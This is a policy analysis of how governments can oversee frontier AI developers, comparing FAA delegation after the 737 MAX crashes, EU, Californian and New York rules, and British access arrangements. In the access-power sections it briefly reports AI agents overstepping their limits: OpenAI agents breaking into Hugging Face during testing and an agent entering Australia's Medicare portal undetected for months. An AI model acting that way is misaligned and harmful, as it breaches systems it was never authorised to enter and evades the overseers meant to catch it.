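### What the FAA knew about the new software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

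Boeing had evidence by November 2012 that an MCAS malfunction could be dangerous. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the result. No rule specifically required them to report it to the FAA, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them did.

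In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing did tell the FAA about MCAS, and some of its documents called the software new, but describing it as an addition gave the regulator less reason to look at it closely.

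In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot did. FAA test pilots knew about it because they took part in the test flights, but they didn't tell the other FAA offices.

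Boeing staff raised two of the problems that later contributed to the crashes, but neither concern reached the FAA. In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that repeated activation broke no requirement and made only minor adjustments.

The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing, leaving the company to judge the risk of its own system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had been unable to assess independently whether Boeing was doing this work adequately.

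In 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification procedure, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The procedure relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, and Boeing did not flag MCAS, as Gates reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021).

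### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail control. The crew landed safely but didn't record what had solved the problem. The next day, on the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

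Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. FAA managers had also overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. More government engineers would have made little difference if managers had overruled them too.

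### What the FAA took back, and what it has returned

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information. The FAA approves the individual representatives, who can speak to the agency directly. Supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work face penalties. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the safety finding.

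The law also required an expert review of delegation. The resulting report, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against representatives, but that managers could still punish them through their pay or layoff ranking.

Separately, the FAA took over from Boeing the final check on each new aircraft, issuing the airworthiness certificates itself for the 737 MAX from 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner, from 2022. These certificates cover individual aircraft, not the design, according to Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority 737 MAX 787 Airworthiness*. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced a trial in which it and Boeing would issue certificates on alternating weeks. Eight months of data showed comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks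 and the FAA's, so the FAA (2026) fully restored Boeing's authority from 20 July.

This was a sensible way to test a delegate, because the regulator could compare its own findings with the company's on similar products. But checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is much more routine than judging new software, and the FAA has stayed more directly involved in the latter. Before approving a smaller model, the MAX-7, in August 2026, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and human factors, according to an FAA statement (2026). The review took almost a decade. The inspector general's page still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit as open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to old designs.

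### The breast-implant fraud

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. Governments authorise and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

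Courts disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was liable. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

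The EU's newer medical device rules, which have applied since May 2021, require audits every year and a surprise audit at least once every five years. Auditors must also test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

A surprise visit might well have exposed PIP, but it would have helped the FAA little, because the agency's own representatives already knew about the test pilot's result and didn't report it.

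### The case for delegation

Airliners had become extremely safe under a system that delegated most certification work. In many cases, company representatives performed more than 90% of the certification activities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and only one passenger death on US airlines in more than a decade. The reviewers concluded that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*).

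The American figure slightly overstates how well the system works, because it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Much of the safety record is also due to pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation. Still, the record is strong evidence that a regulator can delegate most of its work without making flying dangerous, and the FAA could never have hired enough engineers to do all of that work itself.

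Aircraft certification is less independent than some advocates of independent checks on AI suggest. Boeing's employees made most of the findings in the certification of the 737 MAX. Yet the Federation of American Scientists, arguing for its clearinghouse of AI auditors, contrasts AI companies with aircraft manufacturers, which it describes as subject to independent testing and certification.

### What makes delegation work

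Spot checks are the cheapest safeguard, but random ones would probably have missed MCAS. If the FAA had rechecked ten of the 91 certification tasks at random, it would have had an 11% chance of picking any particular one. Random checks are good at finding widespread carelessness or fraud, such as PIP's. To find a single dangerous mistake, the regulator has to review the newest and most hazardous items itself. It also needs a rule requiring another review of an item whenever the company changes the design.

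The company's representatives must be able to report a concern without going through their managers, and they need to know that they should. Boeing's representatives asked good questions, but colleagues answered them and the matter ended there. A duty to report unresolved safety concerns, even when no rule has been broken, would have given the FAA a chance to disagree with the answers.

A report would help only if someone at the regulator could understand it. Some of the FAA engineers overseeing Boeing were new and had limited experience of certification, and each aircraft programme had just two technical staff. Delegation gradually removes the work through which government engineers would gain experience, so a regulator has to keep doing a share of the difficult assessments, even when the company could do them faster.

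Penalties also have to be large enough to matter to a large company. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made over roughly the period of the violations. The FAA can also be slow to remove a bad representative, and in one case it took more than three years.

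### How AI companies assess themselves

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. They then test their own models and report whether the risk is acceptable. This gives them more freedom than Boeing had, because the FAA wrote the standard that Boeing's employees applied, while an AI company usually chooses the threshold and the test and also judges the result. California has required large developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026, but it doesn't approve the contents.

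Outside testers can spot-check these judgements. When AISI's Zero Energy test supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for two models, it gave the public a reason beyond OpenAI's word to believe the rating. But such tests still need the company's consent.

The EU AI Act makes self-assessment a formal legal procedure. For most uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, and AI in medical devices follows the device rules. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as it documents and registers that decision. These rules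 were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

Separate EU rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and those that signed the EU's code of practice also send the EU AI Office a report on each model. The code generally expects them to use independent evaluators as well, but allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one. The company still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release. The possible fines are much more serious than Boeing's settlement, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

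The AI Office supervises only a handful of frontier developers, which gives it one advantage over the FAA. It could pick the most worrying claim in each model report and have its own staff or contractors repeat the test behind it. But few of its staff have done this work before.

### Licensed verifiers in the draft American law

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire private inspectors, called "independent verification organizations", which the director of the US testing centre would license and oversee.

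The verifiers would assess whether a company had reduced the risks of hacking, biological and other weapons, and loss of control to an acceptable level, not just whether it had followed its own framework. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the labs. That is plausible, and a private verifier could also pay higher salaries than the government can.

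But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as PIP did, and the clearinghouse proposal is meant to avoid that conflict of interest. The threat of losing its licence would restrain a verifier only if the centre could tell a bad audit from a good one. The draft would help by authorising $100 million a year for the centre for three years and giving it special hiring powers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That funding would pay for about 285 technical posts, although Congress could appropriate much less than it authorised.

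The verifiers would also have limited power. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers would not need government approval to release a model, and Transformer adds that they could ignore their verifiers' recommendations. An audit could therefore find a serious problem without delaying the release. At a minimum, the verifier should have to send the centre its full findings, including any disagreement with the company, before the release date. The centre should also choose the verifier, or at least repeat part of every audit.

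The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill would block some state AI laws for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that provision a "non-starter", and most Democrats found it too broad. The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill by mid-2026 and were trying to pass parts of it separately. They will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

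### Cost, speed and depth

Under delegation, the company pays for most of the work, but the government still has to pay for people who can check it. Two experienced overseers for each frontier developer would cost about as much as two resident inspectors.

Self-assessment can start as soon as a law takes effect, but licensing verifiers takes longer. The EU adopted its new medical device rules in April 2017, and the first notified body qualified under them in January 2019. An AI scheme could move faster because it would need far fewer verifiers, but a year from the law to the first useful audit would still be quick.

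Under delegation, the people who evaluate a model can handle the hardest tasks because many of them built it or have worked closely with those who did. The government gains little of that ability. It avoids hiring lab alumni by relying on the judgement of people whom the labs still employ or otherwise pay. Delegation is therefore safest for routine tests that government staff already know how to repeat, and riskiest for a new danger that only the developer understands.

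## Legal powers to demand information and model access

Companies that assess their own models also keep most of the evidence. A law can require them to give some of it to the government, and bank regulators and the FDA have used such powers for decades. The European Union has such a law for frontier AI, California and New York have passed weaker ones, and Britain still relies on companies agreeing to share.

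### What a government can demand

A law can require a developer to publish documents, answer questions, hand over internal records or open a model for testing. Officials might use these powers if they worried that a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

A publication rule would give officials the company's safety framework and a summary of its tests. This costs the government almost nothing, and journalists and academics read the documents too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework had promised. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework, but nobody outside the company could have raised the point without the document. A trained policy official can compare a company's actions with its framework in this way. But the company decides what to write, and a summary can easily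 leave out failed runs.

Officials with a legal power to ask questions could find out whether a company's tests covered the software that controls power stations. They would need to ask precisely, because the company will answer yes to "Did you test for cyber risk?" Someone who has run evaluations would ask for the success rate with safeguards off and the largest budget the company tried.

Internal records, such as complete test logs and monitoring alerts, let officials check those answers. Engineers and statisticians have to search the records, and somebody has to know which ones exist.

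Of these powers, only testing the model produces new evidence, and it requires a full evaluation team with tests ready to run. The team also needs a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power and time to run the tests before release, so the terms of access matter as much as the right to it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

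The EU's scientific panel could prompt a case by sending the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it has to give its reasons. An alert doesn't oblige the European Commission to act, and the Commission can start a case without one.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must already keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they are obeying the rules. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request, which should help staff who don't yet know what to ask for.

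Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can do either only if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The second ground is broad enough to cover most frontier models. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase may well include the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), although the article doesn't mention them.

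If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for refusing access to its model or misleading the Commission. The same maximum applies to breaking the main rules, for example by failing to reduce a serious risk, so a company gains little by hiding the evidence. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The general procedural rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before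 the Commission decides on a measure. The Commission must also adopt implementing rules that set out further details, such as how to choose outside experts.

Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk uses did not change these dates. As of early December, the Commission seems to have announced no compulsory evaluation or fine for a model developer, though it may have sent information requests privately.

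Timing is probably the law's biggest weakness. Most of the duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is unclear how far the AI Office could demand access to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

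They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless the two sides agree on another schedule. This gives California some information about unreleased models, which the EU may struggle to get. The developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

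A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover incidents nobody has noticed. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks on an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal. Detecting and disclosing the intrusion took months. The executive wants any reporting rule to come with monitoring of agents as they run.

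California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and the EU's maximum fine would be about 600 times as large.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows the Californian law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks, so its staff know how to obtain records from reluctant companies.

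Neither law lets state officials test a model. Federal law doesn't currently override either of them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, but an order can't cancel a state law by itself. The federal draft that would have blocked some of these laws stalled in 2026. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US testing centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but developers could still refuse to show it their models. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect let the centre continue its current work with more stability.

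### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the federal government used a much stronger power under export law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company supplies sensitive technology to a foreigner, even one living in the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public, and Congress has exempted such decisions from most court review.

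On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both, probably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July. The testing centre's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic during the dispute. But Transformer reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access.

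Conner and the Center for American Progress both call the resulting system licensing in practice. Developers now know that the government can take a model off the market without proving anything in public, so they have a strong reason to ask before releasing one. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The administration replies that its June executive order rules out a mandatory licence. This is true, but the government could still take a model off the market. In some ways a formal licence would be easier on developers, because it would have written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

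Export controls are a poor way to learn about a model. They let the government stop a release but don't entitle it to see test logs or obtain a version without safeguards. Officials can bargain for those things, but what they get depends on who has influence at the time.

### Voluntary access in Britain

AISI's access to models depends on promises that companies made around the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and some companies didn't keep them. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused, which was about the only penalty available.

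The arrangement ran into more serious trouble in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI. Muncaster describes the request more strongly, as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. British officials raised the matter with the labs and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had kept its access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

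Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They seem to have counted from Politico's story on 24 September to The Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Either way, it was long enough to matter, because AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days and a company could release a model within 17.

A British access law might not have helped. The companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and they had more to fear from the one that had just used export controls. Diplomacy restored access, and the labs' interest in AISI's findings must have made that easier.

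### The cyber security bill and the committee report

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might give the government some power over AI developers. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act).

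Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model, even a freely downloadable one.

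These accounts are compatible, because a power to investigate incidents could easily include inspection and testing. How far the power reaches in practice will depend on the secondary legislation. But the clause applies through essential services, which suggests that it doesn't require every developer to submit each new model before release. Ministers don't seem to think it does either. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

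The clause is not yet law. Smith expected peers to debate it on 26 October, but the bill hadn't passed by 30 November. That day, the Prime Minister's Office promised a further amendment, which commits the government only to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

Reynolds was also responding to pressure from inside the state. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including downloadable ones, before release, just as aircraft and drug makers accept safety checks.

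Pressure from Parliament came in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI's work but concludes that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. Besides lacking a right of access, Britain has no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment. It also lacks agreed definitions of acceptable risk, which an access law would need so that officials can judge whether the risks they find are too high.

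The other gaps concern unreleased models, irreversible releases, compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules and an international convention. The government should customarily reply within two months, by about mid-January.

The table compares the powers now in force. It leaves out New York, whose law has not yet started.

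| Demand | European Union | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published documents** | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Voluntary |
| **Answers to questions** | Yes | Set reports on incidents and internal risks | Voluntary |
| **Internal records** | Yes, where needed to assess compliance | By subpoena in an investigation | Voluntary |
| **Testing the model** | Yes, on the grounds in Article 92 | No | Voluntary |

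### Limits of compulsion

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the only real threat most governments can make is to close their own markets to them. Reynolds argues that Britain could lose more than the developers if it tried this alone, including access to the tools it needs for cyber defence. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no access law, so something else must explain its 7%, and the EU's extra four percentage points could have several causes besides the AI Act. The EU, a large market with much tougher rules, still gets most models on time. A smaller country can be less confident of this, and would do better to legislate jointly with others.

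Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. FDA officials must by law protect the data that drug companies give them, and the AI Act binds the Commission to confidentiality. The risk is greater when a law requires publication. At the end of 2025 xAI sued California over another of its laws, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law exposed trade secrets and violated free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A company that expects to lose may still sue, because a year's delay is valuable when models become obsolete in months.

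Model weights need the most care, because anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. A government rarely needs its own copy, except for tests that the developer mustn't see. One compromise is to run those tests in a locked room at the company, on computers that only the inspectors control.

Grudging cooperation is the hardest problem to solve through legislation. A willing company may provide a version of the model without safeguards, an engineer to fix faults, and a warning that the next model will make the test obsolete. Fines do less to deter unhelpful answers than false ones, so an unwilling company can still answer every question literally and deliver 100,000 pages on the last day.

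Companies may be open with AISI partly because what they disclose can't lead directly to a penalty. Bank examiners have compulsory powers and still maintain good working relationships with banks, but an AI developer can serve British customers from outside British law more easily than a bank can. Britain could keep AISI as a testing body and give a separate regulator the power to order access when a company refuses. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate with AISI without its staff having to threaten them.

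### Cost and speed

These powers cost little compared with the staff who use them. A case that ran from an information request to an evaluation might occupy two lawyers and three technical staff for six months. At the benchmark of $350,000 per person per year, that would cost $875,000, not counting computing or any court case.

Passing the law usually takes much longer. The NCSC dates the announcement of Britain's cyber bill to July 2024. Ministers introduced it in the Commons 16 months later, on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It reached the Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026), and the AI amendment came four months later.

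| Power | First step | Usable from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | Five years and four months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | One year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Britain's cyber bill | Announced, July 2024 | Not yet law on 30 November 2026 | More than 28 months so far |

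The EU figure is slightly unfair, because lawmakers added specific rules for general-purpose models only after the 2021 proposal. California was quick partly because legislators had already debated most of the issues when considering a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

While a government waits for a law, it can write better voluntary agreements. They should specify how many days before release the testers get the model, whether its safeguards will be off, which logs the company will supply, and what happens if another government objects.

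## Whether compelled disclosure can replace in-house expertise

A government with strong legal powers might hope to manage with very few experts. Developers would have to explain in writing how they tested a model and what they found. Officials would collect the explanations, and people outside government would do most of the checking.

### The case for relying on disclosure

A developer knows more about its own model than any government will. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) that regulators in fields from mutual funds to chemicals depend on information that companies hold and would rather not share. A legal duty to disclose can overcome that reluctance, and a standard form makes omissions easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. An official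 with no training in chemistry can at least see which of the 28 a company has left out.

People the government doesn't pay can also scrutinise what developers publish. Academics can criticise the methods, journalists can compare promises with actions, and rivals have a reason to point out exaggeration. An employee who knows that a published statement is false has something specific to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the state's law, makes a similar case for disclosure combined with independent checks. Voluntary disclosure had clearly left a lot out by 2024, when, on an index the report cites, developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects.

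Disclosure can also change what companies do. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, and the reported totals fell by nearly half in about a decade, although the disclosure law required no reductions. But a company can also lower its reported total by changing how it counts, and when researchers compared some of the reports with readings from government air monitors, they found that measured pollution hadn't always fallen as much.

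A company that tells a regulator about a danger may prompt new rules for all its competitors, who may then retaliate. Coglianese and colleagues therefore expect companies to reveal more through informal, private channels, and warn that total transparency would reduce what governments learn. California's summaries of internal risks are confidential because amendments to the bill removed those assessments from public disclosure, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because academics and journalists can't see these summaries, the state's own staff have to understand them without their help.

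### What the reader still has to do

A regulator has to know what to ask, notice what is missing, reproduce the most important results, and finish in time to affect a decision. A standard disclosure form helps with the first two, but only for dangers its drafters anticipated.

Compelled disclosure helps less with repeating results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting evaluation records, treats complete reporting and repeatable results as separate. A company could fully describe a test's purpose, scoring and limitations but omit a setting that others need to run it. The proposed system automatically flags missing information, as well as scores that differ between reports by more than a fixed 5% threshold. Someone still has to work out whether a difference comes from chance, a different set-up or a mistake.

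The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the committee of British MPs that criticised voluntary access in November, also doubts that legal powers are enough. It concluded that the government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills.

### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street trader, reported steady profits to his investors from trades he never made, and paid those who withdrew money with other investors' deposits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had legal powers to examine him and plenty of free expert help. The SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency received six substantive complaints between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One complainant wrote three times, and the 2005 version listed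 about 30 warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud".

The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff. Its staff caught him in contradictions but usually accepted his explanations, and they never verified his trades with an independent party.

That check would have been fairly simple. Outside experts later did it for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). Madoff's paperwork for one client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. The central depository, which keeps the official record of such holdings, showed 90,200 in his firm's account. In 1992, SEC staff wanted the depository's records but got them from Madoff himself. Examiners later drafted a request to the brokers' regulatory body for trading data but didn't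 send it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

Inexperience was a large part of the problem. One team looked only for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order, because that was its speciality, even though the complaint it received was about other things. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes examiners who recalled "a trial by fire kind of job" with no training, and describes a team made up entirely of lawyers with little trading experience. The SEC did employ investment specialists who would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets, but nobody asked them to help.

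Management failed as well. The two main examinations began six and eight months after the complaints that prompted them, and the SEC had no proper system for tracking tips. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without realising it until he told one of them. Managers moved one team to another project, and it never returned to finish its examination. In the other office, a supervisor told examiners not to contact Madoff's client funds, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit. Kotz also told senators that junior staff were too trusting and got too little support, and that many people didn't believe Madoff could be a fraud (The Washington Times (2009)). He found no evidence that personal ties had influenced the examinations.

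Supporters of disclosure can point out that several private firms with no power to demand information saw the same warning signs of the fraud and stayed away. Their job was easier because an investor can decline to invest on suspicion, without the proof a regulator needs. The firms also couldn't have obtained the trading records that would have settled the matter. The SEC could have, but it needed someone who recognised a good complaint and knew where to request the evidence.

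Bernard Madoff cited the SEC's examinations of his firm to reassure hesitant investors. A government that collects AI safety reports without being able to judge them could give developers the same undeserved credibility.

### Reading one safety report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, whether its models could automate scientific research. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models as very low. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

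Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But the model's system card, a separate safety document, disclosed that five of the 16 participants had first answered differently. After contacting those five, Anthropic said they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection.

The table shows how far three readers could assess the main claims. The lay official has no technical training, the generalist is a data scientist who has taken an evaluation course, and the specialist has designed evaluations. The table draws on METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

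| Claim | Lay official | Trained generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No participant thought the model met the threshold | Can compare the two documents and ask about the five | Can see that 16 people is a small sample and that questioning only those five could bias the result | Can judge whether staff are able to estimate this reliably |
| The model can't fully automate AI research | Can find out what the claim rests on | Can see that one survey is carrying most of the argument | Can test the model |
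| AI research gives early warning for other sciences | Can notice that the report doesn't argue for this | Can ask for comparisons between fields | Needs help from biologists and security experts |
| Ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low | Very little | Can question the reasoning | Can explain how partial automation might still speed up research dangerously |

METR found two more problems in material that Anthropic shared privately. The lowest option on the survey was "below 50%", so Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that as a no, according to a summary by METR (2026). A trained generalist with the questionnaire and the follow-up notes could have spotted both problems. In this case, a legal power to demand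 documents would have made fairly modest expertise much more useful.

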